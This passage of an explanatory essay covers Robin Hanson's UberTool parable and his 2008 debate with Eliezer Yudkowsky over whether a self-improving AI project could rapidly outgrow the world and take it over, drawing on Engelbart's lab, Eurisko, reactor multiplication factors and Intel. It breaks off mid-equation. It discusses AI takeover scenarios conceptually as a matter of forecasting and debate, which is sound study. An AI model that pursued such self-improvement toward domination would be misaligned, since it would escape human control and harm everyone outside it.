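# UberTool: Robin Hanson's parable of the company whose tools improve themselves

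## The investor's question: what UberTool proposes

UberTool is an imaginary company in a thought experiment by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson described it on 12 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also wrote. The company plans to improve a set of tools in secret, using each version to build the next, until it can "take over the world". Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them to invest in it. His post opened a debate with Yudkowsky that ran to dozens of posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, published them in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

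Hanson left AI out of the first post. Three days later, he revealed his purpose by asking why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to improve itself and take over the world if the same story about UberTool sounds unreasonable. Investors have since funded real startups with similar plans, so the question is less fanciful than it was.

### Fast, local, or both

In this debate, "foom" means a very fast rise in an AI's ability that comes from the AI improving itself. In a post of 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky described a rise over weeks or hours. The AI would then be far smarter than anything else around, and could soon deliver technology that humans would need decades to develop.

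Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) repeats a common scale that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014: a slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. "Far beyond" is vague. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the threshold as an AI capable enough to control the fate of civilization, which is close to UberTool's goal.

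A takeoff is local when one project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than the whole economy taking off together. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of a local takeoff. In it, a small team with an AI system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The team finds one big innovation in the AI's architecture, which quickly leads to several related ones, until the AI is better than everyone else put together at some mixture of innovating and stealing. Within days to months, it is more powerful than the rest of the world economy.

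Yudkowsky wrote that most people who reject foom dispute that it would be "fast", while Hanson disputed that it would be "local". Six days after the UberTool post, Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

Hanson has no quarrel with speed as such. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled some two million years of world output as a run of growth modes: long periods, each with a roughly steady rate of growth, which end in a jump to a faster rate. He gave the figures for general readers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article from June 2008. Under hunting and gathering the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years, under farming about every 900, and under industry about every 15.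 The first jump multiplied the growth rate by about 250 and the second by about 60. Another jump of that size would, by straight division, bring the doubling time down to somewhere between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article says a week to a month. His later post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) says a few weeks to a few months, which fits the arithmetic better.)

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted this history with a model in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger, rather than in steps. On his preferred estimate, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and on a suitably drawn graph the farming and industrial revolutions are only small deviations from a straight line. If his model is better, Hanson's count of rare jumps depends partly on the type of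 curve he chose to fit.

### Tools that improve tools

The UberTool post starts from the ordinary fact that companies that make tools also use them. In Hanson's terms, tools of type A "aid" type B if people use A when they improve B. In a graph with an arrow for each such relation, some of the arrows form a circle, called a tool-aid cycle.

In a machine shop, a lathe cuts the fine screw inside a micrometer, which machinists use to measure very small lengths, and a good micrometer helps them build a more accurate lathe. The two tools form a cycle with two links. In a cycle with four, furnaces might produce hardened cutters for lathes, the lathes might make air pumps, and the pumps might make the furnaces hotter.

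Hanson says that tools improve together especially quickly when the cycles are short and the links strong. In an invented example, each link takes a year. Each link in the furnace cycle passes on half of any improvement, so a furnace that is 10% better gives a cutter that is 5% better, and after four years the furnace gains a further 0.6%. Each link in the lathe cycle passes on nine-tenths, so a 10% better lathe gains a further 8.1% after two years, 6.6% two years after that, and still 3.5% on the fifth lap. Even these gains eventually fade. To keep growing, the cycle would have to return more on each lap than it received, and Yudkowsky's later reply depends on that threshold.

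A mutual-improvement storm is a period in which a set of tools improve one another unusually fast. In the post, Hanson says only that such storms usually run out quickly. In his IEEE Spectrum article, he attributes this to diminishing returns. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement to one makes the tractor only a little better, and repeating the improvement helps less each time. In the machine shop, once the lathe cuts a good enough screw, the micrometer's errors come mostly from room temperature and the machinist's grip, which a better lathe can't fix.

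Hanson counts at most three storms in human history with effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy, though the post does not name them. That standard is very high. Hanson's article ranks even fire, writing and computers far below whatever set off the farming and industrial eras. An advance in one small sector would not be enough. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued, would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was then under a tenth of US output. Improving human labour could have a much larger effect, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. UberTool would therefore need tools that help with nearly everything people do, not just better lathes.

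### The plan and the prize

UberTool believes it has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to spend millions of dollars on rapid rounds of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and concentrate on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It will continue until it can "take over the world," meaning that its costs are so low that it could enter most industries and dominate them by underselling everyone else.

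Hanson later described the scenario as one in which a small part of an old growth mode gets a head start on a new, faster one. Suppose, for example, that UberTool's yearly output is $10 million and doubles every month, while the rest of the world keeps doubling every 15 years. World output in 2008 was about $50 trillion a year. UberTool would need a little over 22 doublings to match it, which would take under two years, and the rest of the world would grow by less than a tenth in that time. The difficulty is in assuming that one firm could grow that fast alone.

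An investor breaks even on average when the probability of success times the prize equals the stake. If the stake is $10 million and the investor's share of a successful UberTool would be worth $10 trillion, a fifth of one year's world output, the break-even probability is one in a million. By this calculation, the investor should put in the money if the chance of success is any higher.

This calculation assumes that the ten-trillionth dollar is worth as much to the investor as the first. Few individuals value money that way. Someone who has $100 million and values each doubling of wealth equally would need a chance of about 0.9% before risking a tenth of it on the same prize, which is about nine thousand times the chance calculated above. A big fund that spreads its money over many long shots would need a chance closer to the original figure.

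Hanson granted that, with gains so enormous, even a very tiny probability of success might tempt an investor. But he asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had that small a chance.

The historical record is little help in estimating UberTool's chance of taking over the world. Suppose a million toolmaking firms have come and gone and none has done so. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, the break-even figure, there would still be a 37% chance that none succeeded, so the failures do not rule that figure out. They do not support it either, because they fit a chance of one in a billion even better, and at those odds the $10 million stake has an expected return of $10,000. The decision depends on the difference between these two chances, and nobody has an instinct for it, so the investor needs evidence specific to UberTool.

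### What readers wanted to see

Some of Hanson's readers judged UberTool as investors would. One, answering as a professional, called the deal unfundable and asked for a working prototype, testimony from outside experts, founders who had put at least 20% of their own wealth into the project, and in time a proper business plan with a first target industry and a date for getting the money out. Another wanted a credible road map with useful stages along the way. UberTool has almost nothing to show them, because it plans to sell almost nothing until the end. But even a secretive firm could let an investor in, under a promise of silence, to check whether its toolmakers finish each round of improvements faster than the last, as they must if the plan is working.

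One reader objected to the plan itself, arguing that storms of this sort have always depended on contact with the outside world, for feedback as well as money, so a closed process of improvement would stall. Hanson's own economics supports the objection. He had written that June that most small gains come from the people who build and use a thing, and few come from research labs. A company that hides its tools has only its own staff as users. The plan could still work if the staff can generate enough of the necessary feedback themselves, and Hanson's next example, Douglas Engelbart's computing laboratory, is relevant to whether they can.

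Other readers asked why UberTool wanted their money at all. One compared the pitch to television advertisements that promise a fortune from working at home. If the opportunity is so good, why is the advertiser recruiting? The suspicion is fair but not conclusive because, as another reader pointed out, knowing the path up a mountain does not mean you can pay for the climb. UberTool has given up the usual way of paying, which is to sell each improvement and spend the proceeds on the next.

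That reader had a harder demand, that UberTool show it had a method for finding sets of mutually aiding tools and had not just stumbled on one it liked. The reader argued that there may be trillions of possible paths, of which millions would work and billions could be made to sound amazing. An investor therefore learns little from an impressive plan, and would learn much more from an account of how the firm sifted good plans from bad. The demand is sound, but the figures are odd. If millions of paths work among billions that sound amazing, about one impressive plan in a thousand succeeds, which is a thousand times better than the investor's break-even odds. On those figures, an investor should fund UberTool without asking about its method. But this calculation depends on there being millions of paths to world domination, which is the very thing in doubt.

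Once UberTool is more powerful than every government, no court can make it honour its shares, so they may be worth less the more completely the plan succeeds. The same reader wanted some guarantee that the firm would be friendly, at least to its backers. Investors must multiply the return they expect from success by the chance of getting paid. If a victorious UberTool has only a one in a thousand chance of honouring its shares, the break-even chance of success rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

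In a comment kept in the book, Yudkowsky proposed judging UberTool by the size of its innovation. It would have to be doing something of the same order as the invention of "animal brains, human brains, farming, and industry". He took this list from Hanson, but thought that including farming set the standard too low. If the firm's idea looked, without exaggeration, like a much larger innovation than farming, he asked, why should its effect not be at least as large as farming's? He added that investors have a motive to exaggerate.

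The test is hard to use because someone has to apply it in advance. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* Hanson lists sex, language, writing and electronic computing among the things that look big enough to have changed the growth rate but apparently did not at the time. An investor who had backed each of them because it looked big enough would have been wrong about growth every time.

Yudkowsky also said he would be highly sceptical of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool would not act that way. The professional investor among the readers, by contrast, had refused to go ahead without that kind of talk.

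Another reader thought historical cases were probably the strongest way to show that something so big was even slightly possible. Hanson posted such a case the next day.

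## Hanson's case: Engelbart had a long head start and did not pull ahead

Hanson's case was Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer who led a computing laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, California. In *Engelbart as UberTool?*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 13 November 2008, Hanson called him the person he knew who had come closest to carrying out a plan like UberTool's. Engelbart is best known for inventing the computer mouse, which was a by-product of a much larger project.

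### A team that builds its own tools

In the winter of 1950–51 Engelbart was 25, newly engaged and in a steady job. He recalls in Landau and Clegg's *The Engelbart Hypothesis* (2009) that he was embarrassed to find he had no further goals. He came to think that humanity's problems were growing more complex and urgent faster than people's ability to cope, and that anything that helped people handle complexity would help with all their other problems. He had worked with radar during the war, and he imagined people at similar screens, thinking together through a shared computer. Computers at the time punched cards and printed on paper.

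He called this augmenting the intellect, which *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963) defines as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He expected people to need new skills and methods as well as computers, and expected them all to develop together.

Hanson's post cites *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), the report in which Engelbart first laid out the plan. Engelbart proposed to augment computer programmers first, and gave nine reasons. Some were practical. For example, a program either works or it doesn't, so improvement is easier to see in a programmer than in, say, a diplomat. The ninth reason was that the research itself needed a great deal of programming, so any tool that helped programmers would also help them build the next tool faster. Engelbart called this the "basic regenerative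 feature" of the plan, and later called the strategy bootstrapping. In Hanson's terms, it is a tool-aid cycle with a single link.

Engelbart wanted to let a group of four to six people work freely and get good at whatever programming their own research required. They would first put up "quick and rough scaffolding", then use it to build something better. Once they had shown that the idea worked, one group would keep making tools for the researchers and another would make systems for the outside world.

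The report also includes an imaginary demonstration by a fictional user named Joe, who says that three augmented people working together are "perhaps ten times as effective" as three similar people without the system. That figure was a hope, written before the laboratory had built anything.

### What the laboratory built, and how it ended

Engelbart's funding came slowly, but it was considerable by the end of the 1960s. One agency turned him down because Palo Alto was too far from the centres of computer expertise for him to find staff. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding him in 1963, and NASA and the Air Force joined in. The cover page of Engelbart, English and Evans (1969), *Study for the Development of Computer Augmented Management Techniques*, records one two-year contract worth $1,515,222, or roughly $9 million at 2008 prices. UberTool's planned "millions" are on the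 same scale.

The team built the On-Line System, or NLS, which let users write, edit, link and file text on a screen, using a mouse with one hand and a five-key pad with the other. Engelbart demonstrated it at a conference in San Francisco on 9 December 1968. The engineer Charles Irby remembered people as "spellbound" (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*). Afterwards Irby approached the chief engineer, Bill English, and talked his way into a job.

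Hanson wrote that the team introduced the world in 1968 to the mouse, videoconferencing, email and the web, but this needs some correction. According to English, whom Landau and Clegg quote, the team simulated the videoconferencing, the multiple windows and the networking. It added its mail feature in 1969. Its hypertext linked documents on the laboratory's own computer, so it was much more limited than the web. Engelbart's lead in ideas was therefore much longer than his lead in working tools. This does little to weaken Hanson's argument, since he holds that the team did not lack ideas.

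The decline began with an attempt to find more users. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered his laboratory as the information centre for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He hoped that the network's programmers would start working in NLS, but most of them wanted a library. They already had simpler programs for mail, and the NLS mail program never spread beyond the laboratory. In 1970 and 1971, English and several other veterans left for Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, where researchers redesigned the system to be easier to use.

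In October 1973 Richard Watson, one of the laboratory's managers, wrote in an internal memo that his colleagues had often had to view the network's needs in terms of NLS, and had sometimes misread them as a result. A team that builds tools for itself learns what suits its own work, so the memo fits the complaint of the reader who had told Hanson that a closed process of improvement would stall.

In 1972 Engelbart also put the whole staff into compulsory weekly discussion groups, an unhappy experiment in management. Staff aired a good deal of discontent with his leadership, and some later took a commercial self-awareness course for which he offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald rely on a thinly fictionalised account by Jacques Vallée for the most lurid part of this story. Bernstein (2024), reviewing Bardini's book *Bootstrapping*, calls that kind of evidence discomforting, but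 adds that the group's own electronic records reinforce it.

Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed, but this is a few years too early. Bardini and Friedewald put the end of ARPA's money in 1974 and the sale of the project to Tymshare, a computer services company, in 1977. In his own retrospective, which follows *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*, Engelbart said that ARPA and the Air Force paid until 1977, but from 1974 increasingly for other people's goals, and that his own line of research "virtually stopped". He remembered about 18 staff in 1969 and 45 in 1976, while Bardini and Friedewald say there were some 30 by 1969. The later date slightly strengthens Hanson's case, because it means bootstrapping had about a decade to work.

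### The argument

Hanson drew the moral on 15 November in *Friendly Teams*. Put as premises and a conclusion, the two posts run roughly as follows.

1. Computers were the most powerful invention of the century, and computer tools are unusually good at improving one another.
2. Engelbart understood this by 1962, along with much of what the tools would look like, when few others did.
3. For years he led a skilled team whose purpose was to build tools that would help it build better tools.
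4. The team did not come close to displacing anyone, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.
5. So nobody should expect a small team to take over the world this way, and those who expect it of a small team of AI minds need to explain why AI is different.

Hanson's explanation is that an effective tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Engelbart would have learned what to build but would still have lacked the thousands of details that make it work.

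An invented example shows how this affects the size of a lead. Suppose a tool's quality depends on four big insights, and each team has an even chance of finding each one. The average team finds two, and one team in sixteen finds all four, which makes its tool twice as good as the average. If quality instead depends on 10,000 small insights, the average team finds 5,000, and even a team that beats more than 99% of its rivals finds only about 5,150, a lead of 3%. The arithmetic assumes that finding one insight does not help a team find the next. Engelbart's strategy was to make each insight help with finding others, and the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky had in mind would work the same way.

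*Friendliness Factors*, posted on 16 November and reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, lists fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. One is what Hanson called "lumpy design", meaning that quality varies more when it depends on a few crucial choices. Leads also grow when earlier wins help a competitor win again, and shrink when competitors need inputs from each other, share standards, or can see what the others are doing. Engelbart's laboratory did badly on nearly all of these counts. It bought its computers from other companies, showed its best work at a conference, and lost its senior engineers to Xerox.

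Hanson also applied the list to history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, whereas the first societies to farm and industrialise gained far less over their neighbours. He attributed the difference mainly to the fact that information leaked much more easily by then. Leaks between today's AI companies are a test of whether information still spreads that easily.

Yudkowsky accepted all the factors and added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought recursivity and the cumulative advantage that winners carry forward together explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams.

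### Nobody prospers alone

Hanson had a more general reason to doubt that one small group could outgrow everyone else. In *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he first wrote in 1999, before the debate, he argued that futurists habitually imagine things far less dependent on the rest of the world than anything in a modern economy. They picture space colonies that supply nearly all their own materials and energy, though such colonies would be easier to found under the sea or in Antarctica, where hardly anyone wants to build them. He suspected they were imagining the small, largely self-sufficient tribes our ancestors lived in. Worldwide division of labour has made people rich, and he did not expect them to give it up.

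One of Hanson's examples was a "local singularity", his name then for a local takeoff. When he posted selections on Overcoming Bias in November 2008, he said the relevance to his argument with Yudkowsky should be obvious. A local takeoff requires a field of technology in which progress depends only on advances within that field. A small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will, and great progress in that field alone must be enough to take over the world. Engelbart's field did not meet the first condition. In 1963 the only suitable small computer his team knew of cost over $100,000 and held 8,000 twelve-bit words, and the team could not produce a better one by writing software.

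One reader of the reposted essay objected that a company like Google can take what it needs from the rest of the world without sharing everything it builds, and lose only the money it could have made by selling its private tools. This describes UberTool well, since it never planned to make all its own inputs. The objection weakens the essay as an argument against secrecy, but such a company still depends on the rest of the world, because a firm that gets most of its progress from outside can speed up only the part it makes itself.

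A later commenter, in *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of Autarky*, raised a different difficulty, that a fast AI might find it easier to copy itself than to bring humans up to its speed, and interdependence "doesn't do us any good if we're not part of it". Hanson's economics could therefore be right without being reassuring, because AIs could depend on trade with one another and still have no use for people.

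### How much one failure proves

Hanson gave odds of under 1% and ascribed odds of more than 10% to Yudkowsky. He said he relied most on ideas from the study of economic growth, which had proved themselves on many different events, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had worked out himself. But the same day, Hanson also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that his own historical pattern, the series of growth modes, would not continue roughly as before.

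Counted simply as one failure, Engelbart's case hardly helps to choose between the two estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that they applied to toolmaking teams like his, so that either one in ten or one in a hundred took over the world. Then either 90% or 99% would fail, so a single failure favours the one-in-a-hundred estimate by only 1.1 to 1. One reader proposed another candidate, Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s to build a new kind of computer for AI. It did not win Japan the lead its planners wanted, and counting it as a second failure raises the ratio to about 1.2 to 1.

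Another reader suggested IBM, AT&T and the electricity companies of Edison's day, all of which had great market power but owed little of it to tools improving themselves in a tight loop. In *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, one commenter offered the atomic bomb as an "ubertool" demonstrated twice in August 1945. Hanson had already accepted that small teams had at times suddenly gained disproportionate power, but he could not recall one that had got it from tools rapidly improving one another.

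Hanson also acknowledged that Engelbart never tried to take over anything. Engelbart wanted to help everyone, and he planned from the start to make systems for outsiders. His laboratory's failure to dominate the computer industry is therefore weak evidence about a company that hides its tools and means to win. Macroresilience's *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013) takes the usual explanation of why NLS did not spread from the computer scientist Alan Kay: Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and "most people don't want to learn the violin". That explanation also has little bearing on UberTool, because only its own staff would need to learn its tools.

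There is little evidence on whether the team got faster at improving its own tools, which is the question that matters for UberTool. Hanson wrote only that the tools "did not seem" to have made the team radically productive. In *Evaluation and Analysis of an Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, a study for the Air Force, Bair (1974) noted that ten years of effort had gone into developing the system and not into considering its effects. Bair studied attitudes, communication and proficiency among people who used NLS for other work, not how quickly Engelbart's programmers built the next version.

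The gap goes back to the original plan. Engelbart had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought it better to let the team simply start work, because real gains would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If none were obvious after a year or so, he wrote, it would be time to bring in more science. The team would surely have noticed a tenfold gain, but could have missed a steady gain of a few per cent a round amid the changes of computer, the service work and the departures. Hanson's fourth premise therefore holds up well against the possibility that productivity exploded inside the laboratory, but much less well against the possibility of a slow loop of improvement that never ran without interruption.

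Several readers on Overcoming Bias thought Engelbart had been right and Hanson was looking in the wrong place. One wrote that computers did improve one another and transform the world, but that most of the innovation came from people other than Engelbart. Another, replying to a later post by Yudkowsky, pointed out that engineers could not lay out the next generation of chips without the current one. These comments support Engelbart's vision but weaken the case for the UberTool plan. If computing was a mutual-improvement storm, thousands of firms shared it, as Hanson would have predicted.

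The reader who said that most of the innovation came from others also gave the most direct answer to Hanson's challenge. A computer mouse left in a room overnight does not write an operating system, because each advance in computing also takes factories, money and thousands of hours of skilled work. The reader argued that a self-improving AI would need only its present version to make the next. Hanson asked what would make such an AI so much more self-sufficient than a team of people who improve their own tools. A good enough AI could take over the skilled work, but it would still need the factories until it could do without them or buy what they make.

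### Hanson after 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a follow-up post included in the book of the debate, Hanson said the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into the general architecture of thinking are. If they are big, a team that finds one might build an AI that finds the rest faster than all other researchers combined. He thought this unlikely, because innovation mostly comes in small pieces.

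This argument applies lumpy design to minds instead of lawnmowers. It is better than the argument from Engelbart because researchers could observe whether progress in AI comes from a few large discoveries or many small ones, without having to judge how closely a 1960s laboratory resembles an AI. Hanson's account of local takeoff in *The Age of Em* (2016) likewise starts from one big innovation in an AI's architecture rather than a set of tools.

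More recently, Hanson has also taken up the question of how people should regard the minds that come after them. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, a list of his interviews, includes one from August 2023 titled "AIs will be our kids, not our killers". Engelbart's history has no bearing on that question, which is separate from whether one project will leave the rest behind.

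## Yudkowsky's reply: Engelbart's loop was too weak

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Engelbart as a candidate for taking over the world was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the idea more seriously after reading the opening of Engelbart's 1962 report. He replied in several posts between 24 November and 5 December 2008, which are reprinted in the book of his debate with Hanson. He accepted that Engelbart had tools that helped to improve tools, but thought that each round of improvement yielded far too little.

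### How strong is strong enough

Yudkowsky took his measure of strength from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that one split causes. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with layer 57 in place, the team drew out the last control rod in stages, and after each stage the radiation rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches. With k now at 1.0006, the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes.

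If k had been 0.9994, each split would have led to an average of about 1,700 splits, counting itself, before the chain died out. (The formula for this average is 1/(1 − k).) When k is above 1, the total has no such limit. Anyone who had seen the reaction stay under control with 56 layers and expected the same with 57 would have been badly wrong.

The same sum applies to tools. The machine shop's lathe and micrometer have a k of 0.81 per lap, so a 10% improvement to the lathe eventually adds up to an improvement of about 53%.

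Yudkowsky called the reactor analogy inexact because a reactor repeats one event endlessly, whereas an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one. Discoveries also have no common unit, so k for an AI could only be a rough average. One reader fairly objected that a chain reaction is more like a forest fire in dry weather, since no atom splits twice. The reactor illustrates why a threshold matters, but it isn't evidence that self-improvement has one in the same place.

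### A compiler, Eurisko and the mouse

In *Recursion, Magic*, posted on 25 November, Yudkowsky applied k to programs that work on themselves. A compiler translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes the program faster without changing what it computes. If an optimizing compiler compiles its own code, it gets faster. Compiling itself again normally gains nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same choices.

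He allowed for one exception, a compiler with so many possible speedups to search through that it usually runs out of time. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster. It can then do 20% more optimizing in the same time, so the next version runs at 1.24 times the original speed instead of 1.2. The one after that runs at 1.248 times, and the series approaches 1.25. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. Even this is generous, because it assumes that 20% more searching yields a 20% larger speedup.

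Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, had much fuller access to its own workings. It ran on rules of thumb, including rules for inventing and changing rules. For example, it began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. But it stopped making progress, even with Lenat helping to weed out bad rules. Yudkowsky thought this was because it changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures, and lacked the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options.

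Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which was why Lenat moved on to Cyc, a huge hand-built store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky answered with a list of his earlier posts. Eurisko shows that a program can rewrite its own rules and still have a k below 1, but it doesn't show whether the program lacked insight or knowledge.

Yudkowsky's first answer about Engelbart was that a computer might give people a 10% advantage at various problems, including some to do with computers, but a mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice", so k stays below 1. The result might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Yudkowsky ranked changes by how much else they affect. A change to the brain's own methods affects all the skills and knowledge the brain produces, whereas a mouse helps only with particular tasks.

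Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern computers was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". He also asked why Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind, when many innovations have widened the range of things people can usefully change. Yudkowsky replied that his 10% had meant a gain in intelligence, and that a gain counts only if people can reinvest it in making still better tools. He said office work isn't a candidate, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

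The distinction is sound, since a tenfold gain in typing invoices does not improve the next generation of computers. But Hanson had asked specifically about making computer tools, and the mouse is an easy example to dismiss. Yudkowsky granted that people use programming languages to write better programming languages, but he did not estimate how large the gains from that loop had been.

### Engelbart's 20% becomes 2%

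Yudkowsky replied in full the next day in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. He thought Engelbart had assumed that the visible part of thinking was most of it, a classic mistake of early AI research. People notice the word "apple" when they use it, but not the processing in the visual cortex that lets them imagine an apple upside down. They knew about apples long before they knew they had a visual cortex. Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a lot from a single paper.

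Suppose Engelbart expects better text editing to make a writer 20% more productive, but overestimates by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is 2%, because cut and paste doesn't help with the rest of the work, which is thinking of good sentences and good arguments. If the same holds for inventing computer systems, the team gets one modest boost, which does very little to speed up the next round.

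The factor of ten is a supposition, and neither man had a measurement to replace it. It may also underestimate the gain from Engelbart's actual plan, which was to help programmers first. A programmer who handed in punched cards and waited hours for the result probably lost a larger share of the day to the equipment than a writer did. But even a boost several times larger than 2% could leave k well below 1.

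Yudkowsky next supposes that the outside world has a thousand times as many brains as UberTool, and that a 50% boost to the firm's productivity leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%. Together, these gains make the firm about 1.7 times as productive, which is far too little to overcome the outside world's advantage. If the firm makes only 1% of the technological progress it uses and gets the rest from outside, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. To double its overall rate of progress, it would have to work about a hundred times faster. Yudkowsky thought a 0.5% gain would be too small to notice, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that slow them down by far more.

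Yudkowsky therefore agreed with Hanson that UberTool would fail. He wrote that Engelbart could not have got far ahead of the world in computing if he had tried it, because software and hardware take too much human labour. The outcome would be different, in Yudkowsky's view, if the tool "was itself a mind" and could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

Hanson blamed Engelbart's failure on the lack of thousands of small insights, and Yudkowsky blamed it on the lack of thousands of engineers. These explanations are easy to reconcile, since both imply that a small team of people with better screens will stay small. They lead to different predictions only when something other than people can supply the insights, so we can't tell from Engelbart's history which one is right.

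### Who owns the factory

In *Total Nano Domination*, posted on 27 November, Yudkowsky argued that a firm's gains can build on one another only through the steps it carries out itself. Even a team of brilliant programmers has to buy chips and electricity. But he didn't think Engelbart would have succeeded by making his own chips and power, because the returns from using computers to make computers were too low.

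His contrasting example was molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom. A nanofactory could make its own parts and solar cells. He guessed that someone in 1950 who received a modern computer could not use it to take over the world, because the computer industry depends on a chain of chip factories. Someone who received a nanofactory with a library of designs might be able to.

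But he did not think nanotechnology would necessarily lead to a local takeoff. Machines can make 25% of themselves, then 50%, then 90%, so rival countries might approach full self-replication together. Someone would also have to design and debug the weapons. The danger grows when research becomes part of the loop. He imagined a race to build uploads, which are human minds copied into software. If one country's uploads run 10,000 times as fast as people, a lead of 50 minutes gives that country nearly a year of extra research time. He said he didn't really believe in this scenario, but offered it to show that races become less stable as each competitor does more of its own supply and research.

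Hanson posted his essay on self-sufficiency the same day. When Yudkowsky commented that nanotechnology would encourage automation, Hanson replied that automation and local production are separate, since different groups could each automate one part of production and trade. Yudkowsky pointed out that a typical computer uses its own processors instead of sending hard calculations to specialised ones elsewhere. Cloud computing has since made that example look weak, and Hanson's distinction between automation and local production still holds.

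### Engineers who run on their own chips

Hanson kept asking what "recursion" meant, so Yudkowsky tried to settle the question with mathematics in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December. He began with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and announces that he has discovered recursion. His total earnings after t years are now $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, so they still grow linearly.

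If he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, his holding y grows at 4% a year, so dy/dt = 0.04y and y = $100,000 × e^(0.04t). It doubles about every 17 years. Yudkowsky tests for the difference by imagining that $10,000 drops from the sky. An investor who reinvests half of any money he finds will earn more from then on, whereas the earnings of someone who buys one fixed $100 bond a year will hardly change. Reinvesting 0.1% also counts as a loop, but any stronger loop would easily outgrow it.

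He applied the test to the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design computers. At the time, computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that the doubling would take 19 months if Intel's engineers had computers ten years older, and 17 months if they had computers ten years newer. He invited correction from anyone who worked at Intel.

Jed Harris, who had run an AI lab in Intel's process engineering area, answered in the comments under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He wrote that progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. He said chip design depended heavily on simulation, and a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster on computers from ten years in the future. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea that the engineers relied so much on simulating the physics of their chips.

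Harris also cautiously assumed that more computing power would not improve the manufacturing process, which limits how many transistors fit on a chip. On that assumption, Intel could try far more radical designs, but the number of transistors would rise no faster. Yudkowsky had therefore badly underestimated the feedback loop in design, but may still have been roughly right about the pace of chipmaking as a whole. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, objected to looking only inside Intel, because its chips also help people elsewhere write the software that Intel uses. If so, the loop is stronger than it looks from inside the company, but the whole economy shares it.

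Yudkowsky next imagined that the engineers, their customers and everyone else are uploads running on Intel's chips. With human engineers, chip speed s grows with calendar time t as s = e^t, in suitable units. He supposed that progress really depends on y, the time the engineers experience. Faster chips make that time pass faster, so

dy/dt = s = e^y

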